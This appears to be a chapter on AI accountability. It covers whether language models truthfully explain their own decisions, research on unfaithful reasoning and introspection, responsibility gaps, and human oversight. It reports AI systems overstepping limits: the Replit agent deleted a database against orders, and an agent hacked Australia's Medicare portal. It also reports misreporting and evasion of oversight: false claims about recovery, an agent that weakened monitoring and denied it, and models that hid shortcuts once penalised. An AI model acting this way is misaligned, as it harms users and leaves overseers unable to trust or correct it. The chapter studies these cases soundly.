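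Lindberg's fifth condition, a right to penalise a failure to give an account, requires less than legal personhood. If the council's language model failed to explain why it had rejected the old man's application, the supervisor could stop using it. The clerk would have lost her wages for the same failure, but the model has no evident stake in keeping the work. The company that supplies the model does have a stake, and would have a reason to make sure the next version could explain its decisions.

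## Do AI systems give true accounts of their own conduct?

If the supervisor asks the council's language model why it refused the old man's application, it will give her a reason. It might write that his hospital letter covered only the first week of January, so he could have posted the form in time. She can check the dates on the letter, but that won't show whether they had anything to do with the refusal.

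A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next word, given the text so far. In its training text, people who are asked "Why did you do that?" usually give reasons, so the model does too. It could just as easily give reasons for a decision that another program made. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the training text also includes many people describing their own thoughts, and that a model can learn from their descriptions to sound introspective whether or not it is.

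Fluency is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision. People misreport their reasons too, as the shoppers with the stockings did. With a model, however, researchers can rerun the same decision with one detail changed, or examine the computation while it happens.

### Sums done one way and explained another

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what the company's researchers found when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the full results of the research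 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of adding. The school method of carrying justifies the answer, since it shows why 95 is right. But it would mislead an engineer trying to learn why the model got some other sum wrong, because she would look for a fault in a carrying step that the model never performed.

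On harder problems, the model sometimes made up its working. It claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no sign that it had. When a user suggested a wrong answer as a hint, it sometimes worked backwards from that answer to produce steps that led to it. On an easier problem, finding the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched the computation the researchers saw inside the model. The same model can give both true and false accounts of its working, and a reader has no obvious way to tell them apart.

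The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, so failing to find a calculation is weaker evidence than finding one. It also took people a few hours to understand the results for a question of a few dozen words, which the council could hardly do for every application.

### Hints that go unmentioned

An easier test uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Many recent models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours a particular wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint's influence. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023.

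Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether two reasoning models acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young then tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One kind only reordered the options and rarely changed an answer. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in each case.

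| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data label gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

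On average, models acknowledged the hints that had changed their answers 69.7% of the time, but individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not clearly better. The figures also depend on how researchers measure them. A second way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an average of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice what Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks the difference is due to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. It would be a mistake to quote any of these numbers as the rate at which models tell the truth about themselves, but in both studies every model failed to mention some of the hints that had changed its answers.

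In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the models were told only to choose an option, so some of the answers that omitted the hint may just have been brief. Either way, someone who read only those answers would not have learned about the hint.

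Planted hints are artificial, and models might explain their reasoning more faithfully on ordinary questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested this with questions that had no planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is a model giving the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers. For example, it might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the rivers are swapped, and write a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful overall, but were still sometimes unfaithful.

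### Giving way under pressure

The hints in Young's study always pointed to a wrong option, so the results also show how easily models abandon correct answers. Averaged across hint types, the rate at which models followed the hints ranged from 20.2% to 44.6%, depending on the model. Qwen3.5-27B, which followed hints most often, had answered 84.6% of the questions correctly without them, so many of its switches must have been from a correct answer to a wrong one.

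It can be sensible for a model to defer to a Stanford professor, and if the model says it has done so, the reader can disagree. If it instead presents the professor's opinion as its own conclusion, the reader will think two sources reached the same answer independently. A user who mentions her own guess and asks the model to check it can be misled in the same way.

These hints came before the answer, whereas users often object after it. The two are closely related, and Young cites earlier research by Sharma and colleagues in which five leading assistants consistently moved towards the answers users suggested. If the supervisor writes, "Surely he should have had the money?", the model may reverse its decision and give new reasons. She would learn more by asking without revealing what she thinks, as with the people in Tetlock's experiment.

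### Can a model observe itself?

None of this rules out that models sometimes have real knowledge of their own workings. Lindsey proposes four conditions for saying that a model has described its internal state through introspection:

1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
3. The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
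4. It comes from an internal representation of the state, and is not just the state spilling over into words.

The fourth condition excludes a model that says "I am thinking about love" only because something has made it likely to write the word "love". Lindsey admits that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this condition.

To test the others, Lindsey created internal states whose content he already knew. He recorded a model's internal activity while it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity for a comparison text. The difference was a pattern representing capitals, which he added to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might have injected a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In a successful trial, the model reported an unexpected thought connected with loudness or shouting before anything it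 had written could have revealed the idea. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best settings. They also added details, such as that the thought felt too intense, which Lindsey could not verify and the models may have made up.

Another of his experiments resembles the one in which people defended a photograph they had not chosen. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked about it. The model normally said the word was an accident, but if he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier internal activity, it accepted the word as its own. The visible conversation was the same in both cases, so the model must have been drawing on its earlier internal state. Unlike most people in the photograph experiment, the model normally detected the change, but altering its internal state could make its account false.

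Lindsey says these abilities are highly unreliable and that models still usually fail. The models he tested are now several generations old. The most capable ones generally did best, so newer models may do better.

Other researchers have since found similar abilities elsewhere. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download. The model detected 242 of them in at least 32% of trials and the rest less often. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept, removed it, and only then asked the model about it. With the best prompts, the answers carried up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, roughly half the amount needed to identify it every time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) varied the location of the injection but kept the visible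 text the same. It identified internal components that influence whether a model reports an injection and where the model says it was.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to testing whether models can explain a decision, which takes much more than noticing a planted concept. They used much the same method as the study in which people reported how they chose between homes. The two studies share an author, Adam Morris. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters, each choosing between things of one kind, such as flats or refrigerators. They gave each character random weights for five features, such as ceiling height, but showed the models only examples of the choices. In separate conversations, they then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

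The correlation between the weights the models reported and those they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not been trained on the choices, scored close to zero, so common sense about flats could not explain the result. After further training on examples of accurate reports, the correlations for characters outside those examples rose to 0.74 and 0.75. People had done somewhat better with homes, but the comparison is rough because they were reporting their own preferences, not a fictional character's. The researchers leave open whether the models were introspecting, since learning to choose in a certain way might also have taught them to describe themselves that way.

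### Training models to explain themselves

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to explain whether a hint had changed an answer. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, chosen so that removing the hint would change the answer of a small model, Qwen3-8B, about half the time. Before this training, Qwen3-8B said in only 8.6% of cases that the hint had made a difference. Training raised the share of cases in which it predicted the full outcome correctly from 8.9% to 83.4%. A different model with the same training was correct about Qwen3-8B's answers 58.1% of the time, which suggests that a model has some advantage in explaining itself.

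The researchers trained a copy of the model and left the original unchanged, so the copy was, strictly speaking, explaining another model. It was somewhat like Paul's manager, who had to explain a sale someone else had made, except that it shared almost everything with the model it described. The researchers also warn that people must always check such explanations against more rigorous methods in high-stakes settings.

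A model may also be able to report what it did but fail to admit it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tried to train models to admit what they had done. They used 385 school-level questions, each with one true and one false answer, to train GPT-4.1 to say honestly which answer it had given. Then they gave it long tasks with secret instructions. In one, it had to arrange travel for conference visitors, book only American Airlines even when those flights cost far more, and hide that it was doing so.

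When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the ordinary GPT-4.1 always denied it. The trained version almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had no hidden objective. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. But it was no less likely to carry out the secret instructions, and it reported them whether or not it had succeeded. The experiment shows that a little training in admitting mistakes can carry over to admitting much more serious things. But the model only had to repeat a written instruction, and it might not do as well with a goal it had picked up in training and never seen stated.

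OpenAI has tried a related method that it calls confessions. After answering, the model writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards this report only for honesty. Admitting to cheating should then not lower the model's reward, provided whoever scores the report can tell whether it is true.

Training can also change the kind of reasons a model gives. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) further trained three mid-sized models on rules about fairness and cheating. One version of each model learned ordinary rules, and another learned reversed rules that favoured self-interest. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to reveal that executives had interfered in a decision. Two of the researchers classified the models' justifications without knowing which version had written them.

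Of the original LLaMA model's justifications, 40% cited safety rules and another 40% cited moral principles. After the model was trained on the reversed rules, 85% appealed to self-interest. But when the researchers added an instruction to be honest and fair, all of the retrained model's justifications appealed to moral principle. The opposite instruction made 85% of the original model's justifications self-interested. Qwen's justifications changed less, and Pixtral, the third model, was often incoherent. Another AI model wrote the reversed rules, and that model's style may have affected the results.

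Nguyen and colleagues want organisations to record such justifications and treat them as testimony. They argue that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, not the actor's hidden mental processes. This is reasonable if the forum needs only a defence of the decision, but not if it needs a true report, because the study didn't test whether the stated reasons had produced the choices. A record of justifications could still reveal that someone had changed a model's training or instructions. The models trained on reversed rules stated their position most explicitly and consistently, so a forum should not take a clear, coherent account as a sign of good conduct.

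### Penalties that hide the evidence

Penalizing a model for writing that it is going to cheat can make it mention cheating less without making it cheat less. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also fell on the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the model used 61% fewer words associated with cheating, but signs of cheating in its solutions had risen by 26%. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

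Someone relying on the written reasoning would therefore have missed about one in nine shortcuts at the start and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

Lindberg's distinction between penalising silence and penalising the decision looks especially sensible here, because a principal who punishes every admission teaches the agent to stop admitting things. Confession training tries to avoid this by rewarding honesty separately from task performance.

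### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology investor, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database. It also told him the data could not be restored, but he tried anyway and got it back.

Several parts of an adequate account were missing or wrong. The agent misstated which options were open, which was what Lemkin most needed to know. If he had believed it, he might have started rebuilding data he still had. The agent also failed to say what was uncertain. Telling him that it had not tried to restore the data would have been more useful than a confident verdict.

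Li, Phuong and Tan cite the incident as a case of an agent lying to its user. But the agent lied only if it believed that what it said was false, and its wrong claim about restoring the data doesn't establish that. It may have written what people commonly write after deleting a database without a backup. The agent also explained that it had "panicked", as a human programmer might have. This may have been another borrowed explanation, like the one about carrying the 1, and asking the agent again couldn't settle whether it was.

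Lemkin didn't need to settle it to recover his data, since he could test the claim by trying. But someone deciding whether to use the agent again would want to know if it had guessed or deceived him, because requiring it to check before it answers would help with guessing and do little about deception. More recent agents have also given false accounts: in October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. (Who owes people an explanation after such incidents is a separate question.)

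### What a log can add

A log of the Replit agent's work could show when it sent the command to delete the data, what instructions it had received by then, and whether it had tried to restore any of the data before saying this was impossible. Unlike an explanation, a log that the agent cannot edit does not change when somebody asks a leading question. If the log includes the model's written reasoning, though, that part is as open to doubt as any other explanation. When Anthropic investigates harmful conduct by models, it treats such reasoning cautiously and also looks at what happened in similar runs and what changed the behaviour.

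The council's log might show that the old man's hospital letter arrived on Monday and that the model refused him on Tuesday. It would not show whether the letter counted against him, counted for too little, or made no difference. The model's explanation is that the letter covered only the first week of January. That is at least an answer, and the old man can dispute it if the hospital got the dates wrong. The supervisor can also hold the model to it in later cases.

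She can test the explanation if the log contains everything the model received. She could change only the letter, so that it covers the whole of January, and run the application again several times, because a model's answers can vary. If the model still refuses, the dates were not the whole reason. If it now pays, the dates mattered, but something else may have mattered too, so she should also change details that were not in the explanation, such as his age or surname.

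## Who answers for what an automated system does?

Suppose the supervisor's tests show that the model refuses more applications when she changes only the applicant's surname to a Polish one. Nobody at the council asked for this, and nobody at the company that trained the model knew about it. If the old man has such a surname, somebody ought to explain to him what happened, but it is not obvious who.

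### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that in cases like this nobody is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with responsibility for ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what its product will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. In effect, the operating manual passes control of the product from the manufacturer to the user. A man who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

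No manual can do this for a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory. The argument then runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
3. They therefore lack the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
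4. It would therefore be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of what the machine does.

One of his examples is a set of lifts that learn an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall on average, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed the error in advance, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

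Matthias doubts that human supervisors can solve the problem. Nobody can direct sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building as quickly as software does. He also describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, which would be unnecessary if a pathologist were available to check every diagnosis.

The argument moves too quickly from the second step to the third. People who can't predict each result may still know roughly what can go wrong and how often, and they decide whether to use the machine. A surgeon may know that one patient in two hundred will bleed badly without knowing which one, and she still has to explain to that patient why she operated. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate point, although the decision to sell them that way is much of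 what someone seeking an explanation would want explained.

Matthias's first premise also applies better to blame than to explanation. He says that calling a person responsible can mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that others may fairly resent or praise her. Lack of control is a good reason not to resent someone, but a much weaker reason not to ask her why she used the machine.

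The difficulty does not depend on machines. *Responsibility Gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. One of its cases is a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, drowning nearly two hundred people. The official inquiry found the company extremely sloppy, but the courts could not identify individuals who were seriously enough at fault. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, likewise locate the problem in how people think about responsibility, especially how much importance they give to feelings such as resentment. A gap in blame can also exist without a gap in answers, since the ferry's owners could have explained all their routines and the families might still have wanted somebody to punish.

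### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks AI makes too many people answerable rather than too few. When a self-driving car crashes, many people may have helped cause it and had a duty to guard against such accidents. On his theory, they are all answerable, even if none was at fault or could have foreseen the crash.

In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road is clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, as are any testers, designers, regulators and executives who contributed to it, and that nobody's responsibility shrinks when others share it. Someone who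 contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and it may be right to approach that person first. He excludes anyone whose work played no part in the crash, such as someone who wrote a faulty backup program that never ran.

An injured cyclist can't in practice question everyone who worked on the car, but questioning only a few of them would look arbitrary and unjust.

The cyclist also faces the difficulty that each of them can explain only a part. Carol can say how she tested the software, and Dan can say why he bought the tyres. Even if both are completely honest, the cyclist may not learn why the car mistook fog for a clear road. Kiener accepts that an answerable person need not be able to give a detailed report of what happened, so his theory can guarantee that somebody owes her an answer while leaving her main question unanswered. The old man could be in the same position. The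 company could tell him how it chose its training data and the council how it tested the model, but perhaps nobody could say why his surname mattered.

Kiener also challenges those who believe in the gap to say what else people would need once they could reliably demand answers. He allows for blame when an investigation uncovers a fault, but doubts that people need it otherwise. One reply is that the cyclist may need someone to pay her medical bills, and an explanation may only help her find out who should.

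### Choosing to answer

Kiener has a separate proposal for those who still believe in the gap. He thinks people involved in making or using a system can make themselves answerable for the harm it causes by declaring that they are, much as people acquire an obligation by making a promise. Someone who has been harmed has an interest in being owed an explanation, not just in the chance that somebody will offer one. The declaration can come before or after the harm, but a stranger couldn't make it, because an apology from someone unconnected to the harm would seem pointless or even insulting.

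The proposal does not extend to blame. The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever the autonomous weapons under her command might do. Kiener objects that blame implies fault, so accepting it can't make a commander blameworthy if she did nothing wrong. If she did do wrong, she is blameworthy whether or not she accepted blame.

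Kiener can answer the objection that nobody can create responsibility just by declaring it. On his theory, the volunteer was already answerable, together with everyone else who contributed. By stepping forward, she gives others permission to question her first, so they no longer treat her unfairly by singling her out. Her declaration therefore also offers a way out of the dilemma.

But few people may volunteer. Kiener suggests making the duty a condition of certain positions, so a council might name one officer to answer for each automated system before switching it on. That would be more reliable than waiting for volunteers, but an officer who accepts the duty only to keep her job has not given her permission very freely. To do much more than apologise, she would also need access to the system's records and some authority over its use.

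### Handing work to an AI agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges and declines meetings, and passes on anything that needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour, so she would lose most of the benefit of having it if she approved each one.

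The agent has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a scheduling conflict. But students tend to ask for meetings at short notice, so by the end of the week the agent has mostly turned away students. The head of the group considers supervising them one of her main duties and would never have agreed to this. She wouldn't have noticed the pattern by looking at any single refusal.

Baum and colleagues conclude that she controls the agent mainly before and after it acts. Beforehand, she sets its aims, the limits on what it may do, the considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards, she looks for patterns like this one in what it did and revises her instructions. She answers for that work, so a student who can't get a meeting may ask whether her instructions protected what her position required her to protect, and whether she checked the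 results as carefully as the risks demanded. He doesn't need to show that she could have foreseen the refusal.

She might justify the pattern by showing that her other commitments were more urgent. Or she might offer an excuse, admitting that her instructions should have treated students separately but explaining why she could not reasonably have known this. The student is entitled to an answer even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent weighed his request.

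Baum and colleagues list four points at which such an arrangement can fail. Applied to the students, they look like this:

| Point of failure | What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never told the agent that students should have priority | The head of the group |
| Translation | She told it, but the system couldn't turn her instruction into something the agent could follow | The provider of the system |
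| Compliance | The instruction reached the agent, which went on declining students | The provider |
| Inspection | She never looked at the pattern of refusals, or the records were unreadable | She does if she didn't look, the provider if the records were unreadable |

She is still answerable, but not blameworthy, if everything worked as it should and a student was harmed anyway. She and the provider can both be fully answerable for the same harm. According to Baum and colleagues, deciding whom to approach first is then a problem of governance.

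The list helps find faults, but it also gives each party something else to blame. She can say that the agent ignored her instruction, and the provider can say that the instruction was vague. Neither she nor the student can tell which is true without records of what happened to the instruction. Baum and colleagues therefore require records that the person in charge can read. A million written justifications would not meet this requirement, even if every one were correct, because that person could not read them all. If a high-risk system can't meet such standards, they would postpone its use rather than lower the standards.

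Baum and colleagues also admit that the arrangement is demanding, and that a principal without enough time and help will fail at it. The result may be what they call "oversight theatre", where people write instructions and hold reviews only for appearances. Their account doesn't cover cases where several agents work for several people, so it leaves out much of what organisations now do with AI agents.

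### Overseers who cannot refuse

The council might respond to the trouble over surnames by hiring an officer to approve each of the model's decisions. She receives 420 a day, which gives her one minute for each in a seven-hour day. Her screen shows the model's recommendation but not the hospital letter, so she signs the decision to refuse the old man without having read the letter. If she overrules the model, she must justify it in writing to her manager, who complains when she falls behind.

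The officer is not quite a puppet in Lindberg's sense, since she could have refused to sign. But she didn't really decide the old man's case either. She would have needed enough time and information to judge it, and the power to reject the recommendation without suffering for it. The manager who gave her a minute and hid the letter has to explain those choices, while she has to explain only whether she told anyone that she couldn't do the job.

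She needn't repeat all the model's work to be a real overseer. She could rely on it, as the Singapore registrar relied on the customs figures, if the council had tested it properly and she had time to examine the cases applicants disputed.

People with the time and authority to overrule an automated system may still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, which they were free to reject. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were about 82% and 46%. These differences overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions, because they also include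 the help from right ones, but even the most experienced radiologists often followed a wrong suggestion.

Ben Green reached a similar conclusion about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after reviewing 41 such policies. He found that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate. Baum and colleagues cite more recent empirical work in which human involvement helped legitimise decisions the human had not really controlled.

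In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. This protects the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had signaled it to close, not whether it had closed. Many accounts of the accident nevertheless concentrated on the operators' mistakes.

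The 2018 Uber crash is a harder case for her idea. One of the company's test cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to take over if the car made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been distracted by her phone, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its drivers poorly, and doing too little about people's tendency to lose attention when a machine does most of the driving. Some months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second employee in each car.

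In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

Vasquez could have watched the road and braked, so she owed Herzberg's family an explanation. But she couldn't have told them why the software failed to recognise a woman with a bicycle, or why only one person was in the car. Uber had to address such questions in the safety investigation, so the family did not have to rely on her account alone. Elish's idea fits the criminal case better than the investigation, because the only person the courts punished was the one with the least influence over how the car worked.

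### Blaming the machine

An operator may also try to shift the duty to explain onto the machine itself. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that he could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on his ticket, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not accept claims after travel. He bought his tickets and flew, and the airline refused his claim.

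Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

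Rivers also noted that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Moffatt was entitled to an answer, and only the airline could give one. The airline's argument would have been weak even if he had spoken to an employee, because a business must normally stand by what its employees tell customers in the course of their work. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it is hard to see why they would reason differently.

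Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a person or company sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it.

Matthias's argument can therefore still come up in a Californian court. A developer may no longer argue that the machine acted on its own, but may argue that nobody could have predicted what it would do. The change still helps the person suing, because a claim about what the developer could have foreseen concerns the developer's own conduct, and the court can ask what the developer tested, found and ignored.

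### The Medicare portal

People can't demand an explanation for harm they don't know about. The family of the child in Kiener's example knew about the lorry, but an organisation may not know that someone else's AI agent has been inside its computers.

This happened to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health scheme. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to reach non-public data at one Australian health body. It then hacked into Services Australia's portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. Documents tabled in parliament show how slowly the news travelled:

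| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

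OpenAI sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public. It said that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and had used this to read some internal program files and settings. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information, and it offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach at the United Nations later that month. He said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to come forward (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). According to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), the company apologised for both the incident and its response, saying, "We are sorry and working to do better in the future." It said the breach had happened while it was training a model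 for internal use, without the safeguards it applies to its public products. Albanese then said the company had been constructive and open since the breach came to light.

OpenAI can partly explain the delay. It discovered the breach through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, so it may have been unaware of it for up to 54 days. But OpenAI also has to explain why it didn't know. It had given an agent internet access without the usual safeguards, and apparently nobody read what the agent had done until weeks later, which Baum and colleagues would call a failure of inspection. OpenAI could not plead ignorance after 12 August, yet it waited at least another 29 days, during which anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

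Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying, about a separate case, that neither the company nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour that appears in training. That point is fair for odd behaviour that harms nobody, but much less persuasive for a security flaw in a government website, since security researchers have long known to tell the owner.

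An estate agent must volunteer important facts because he acts for the owner. OpenAI was not acting for Australia, so any legal duty to disclose had to come from another source. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the most serious within two. If a 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email. But the Act requires providers to report to the EU's AI Office, so the rule alone would not have ensured that Services Australia was told.

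Asking in advance may not work either. Fortune also reported that two members of the US Congress had written to OpenAI after an earlier incident to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

Australia's parliament had more success. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared in Sydney before its committee on AI and said the company had introduced measures to prevent a repeat. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent. Like the minister who had never heard of the bridge, Kwon could answer for decisions he had not made himself, provided he had the authority to change how the company worked.

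The government also owed an explanation. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email, and the warning took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. The agency was also responsible for keeping its portal secure, so by Kiener's two clauses both it and OpenAI are answerable for the breach. The government has published 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, but not the review's findings. The documents on the delays became public because Senator Fatima Payman requested them.

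Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", and hopes to legislate in 2027. The review was more cautious about mandatory incident reporting. It recommends only that the government "consider" requiring reports within a fixed time, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

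The effect of a reporting deadline would depend largely on when it starts. If the deadline ran from the day a company discovered an incident, a company that rarely checked its agents' records would rarely have anything to report. If it ran from the day of the incident, companies would have a strong reason to check, but some would miss the deadline despite acting in good faith. Lawmakers could avoid both problems by counting from discovery and separately requiring companies to review what their agents do.

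## What are people owed when a system decides about them?

Nadia applies to an online bank for a €6,000 loan, and its software turns her down within seconds. The bank acts for its shareholders, and the software supplier acts for the bank. Because neither acts for Nadia, Lindberg's five conditions give her no more right to an explanation than they gave the disappointed bidder for the house.

Most job applicants are in the same position. The old man who applied to the council is better placed, because a council acts in its residents' name. Kiener's principle would make the bank answerable to Nadia if it had harmed her in a way it was obliged to guard against, for instance by mistaking someone else's debts for hers. But she can hardly tell whether that happened until she knows why the bank refused her.

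### Why a stranger may have a claim

One argument for giving Nadia the reasons comes from public reason, an idea in political philosophy that John Rawls did much to develop. It requires people to justify the rules they impose on one another by principles that every reasonable person could accept, whatever their religion or outlook. Rawls had constitutions and laws in mind, but the idea can extend to anyone with serious power over other people's lives. On this view, the bank owes Nadia a justification because it is exercising such power over her. She may reject a justification that depends on astrology, but she can't reject a sound rule just because she distrusts statistics.

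The argument is less helpful where reasonable people disagree about what counts as a good reason. Suppose the bank has found that people who apply after midnight repay less often. It may reasonably think this correlation justifies marking them down. Nadia, who applied at two in the morning because she works nights, may also reasonably reply that the pattern is not evidence about her. It is also easier to see why a government must justify itself to everyone than why a bank must.

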